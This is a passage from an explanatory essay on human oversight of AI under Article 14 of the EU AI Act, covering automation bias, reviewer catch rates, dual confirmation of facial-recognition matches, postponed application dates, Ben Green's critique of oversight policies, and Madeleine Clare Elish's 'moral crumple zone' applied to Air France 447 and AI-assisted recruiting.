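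The Act explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias, though the participants were not medical experts and the medical task was simulated. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't require anyone to measure the rate. A provider could supply a stop button, a training course and a warning without knowing whether reviewers catch 80% of the errors or 20%.

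Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%. The gain will be smaller if both find the same faces hard to tell apart, or if the second person knows that the first has approved the match.

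None of this applies yet. The regulation that postponed the Act's accuracy requirements also postponed Article 14 to the same dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the technical standards are late again.

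Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, had already criticised such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Relying on such oversight can make matters worse, because it lets a government adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will correct it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that a system is suitable, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review this case before going ahead.

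The experiments since 2022 mostly support Green's doubts about whether people can oversee AI, although Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that well-placed checkpoints can help somewhat. The experiments also make the proposal more practical, since an agency could plant errors in a trial run and publish the share that reviewers caught, and the number of correct outputs they overrode, before using the system on anyone.

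### Who takes the blame

Even ineffective reviewers can be useful to an organisation, because they can be blamed when things go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

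One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose condition they misunderstood. They made serious mistakes, but they had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. Elish argued that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the design that had left them unprepared.

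A recruiter who must approve 400 AI recommendations a day is in a similar position. If one rejection is found to be discriminatory, the employer can say that the recruiter approved it. The lawyers who filed invented rulings had less of an excuse, since they could have looked up each case.

Measuring catch rates would help tell these situations apart. If an employer knows from planted errors that careful reviewers miss 40% of the model's mistakes under the working conditions it has set, it has chosen to let those mistakes through, and it would be unfair to discipline a reviewer for missing one of them. But a reviewer who approved every case without opening the file would have missed nearly all the planted errors, and the employer could fairly hold that reviewer to account.
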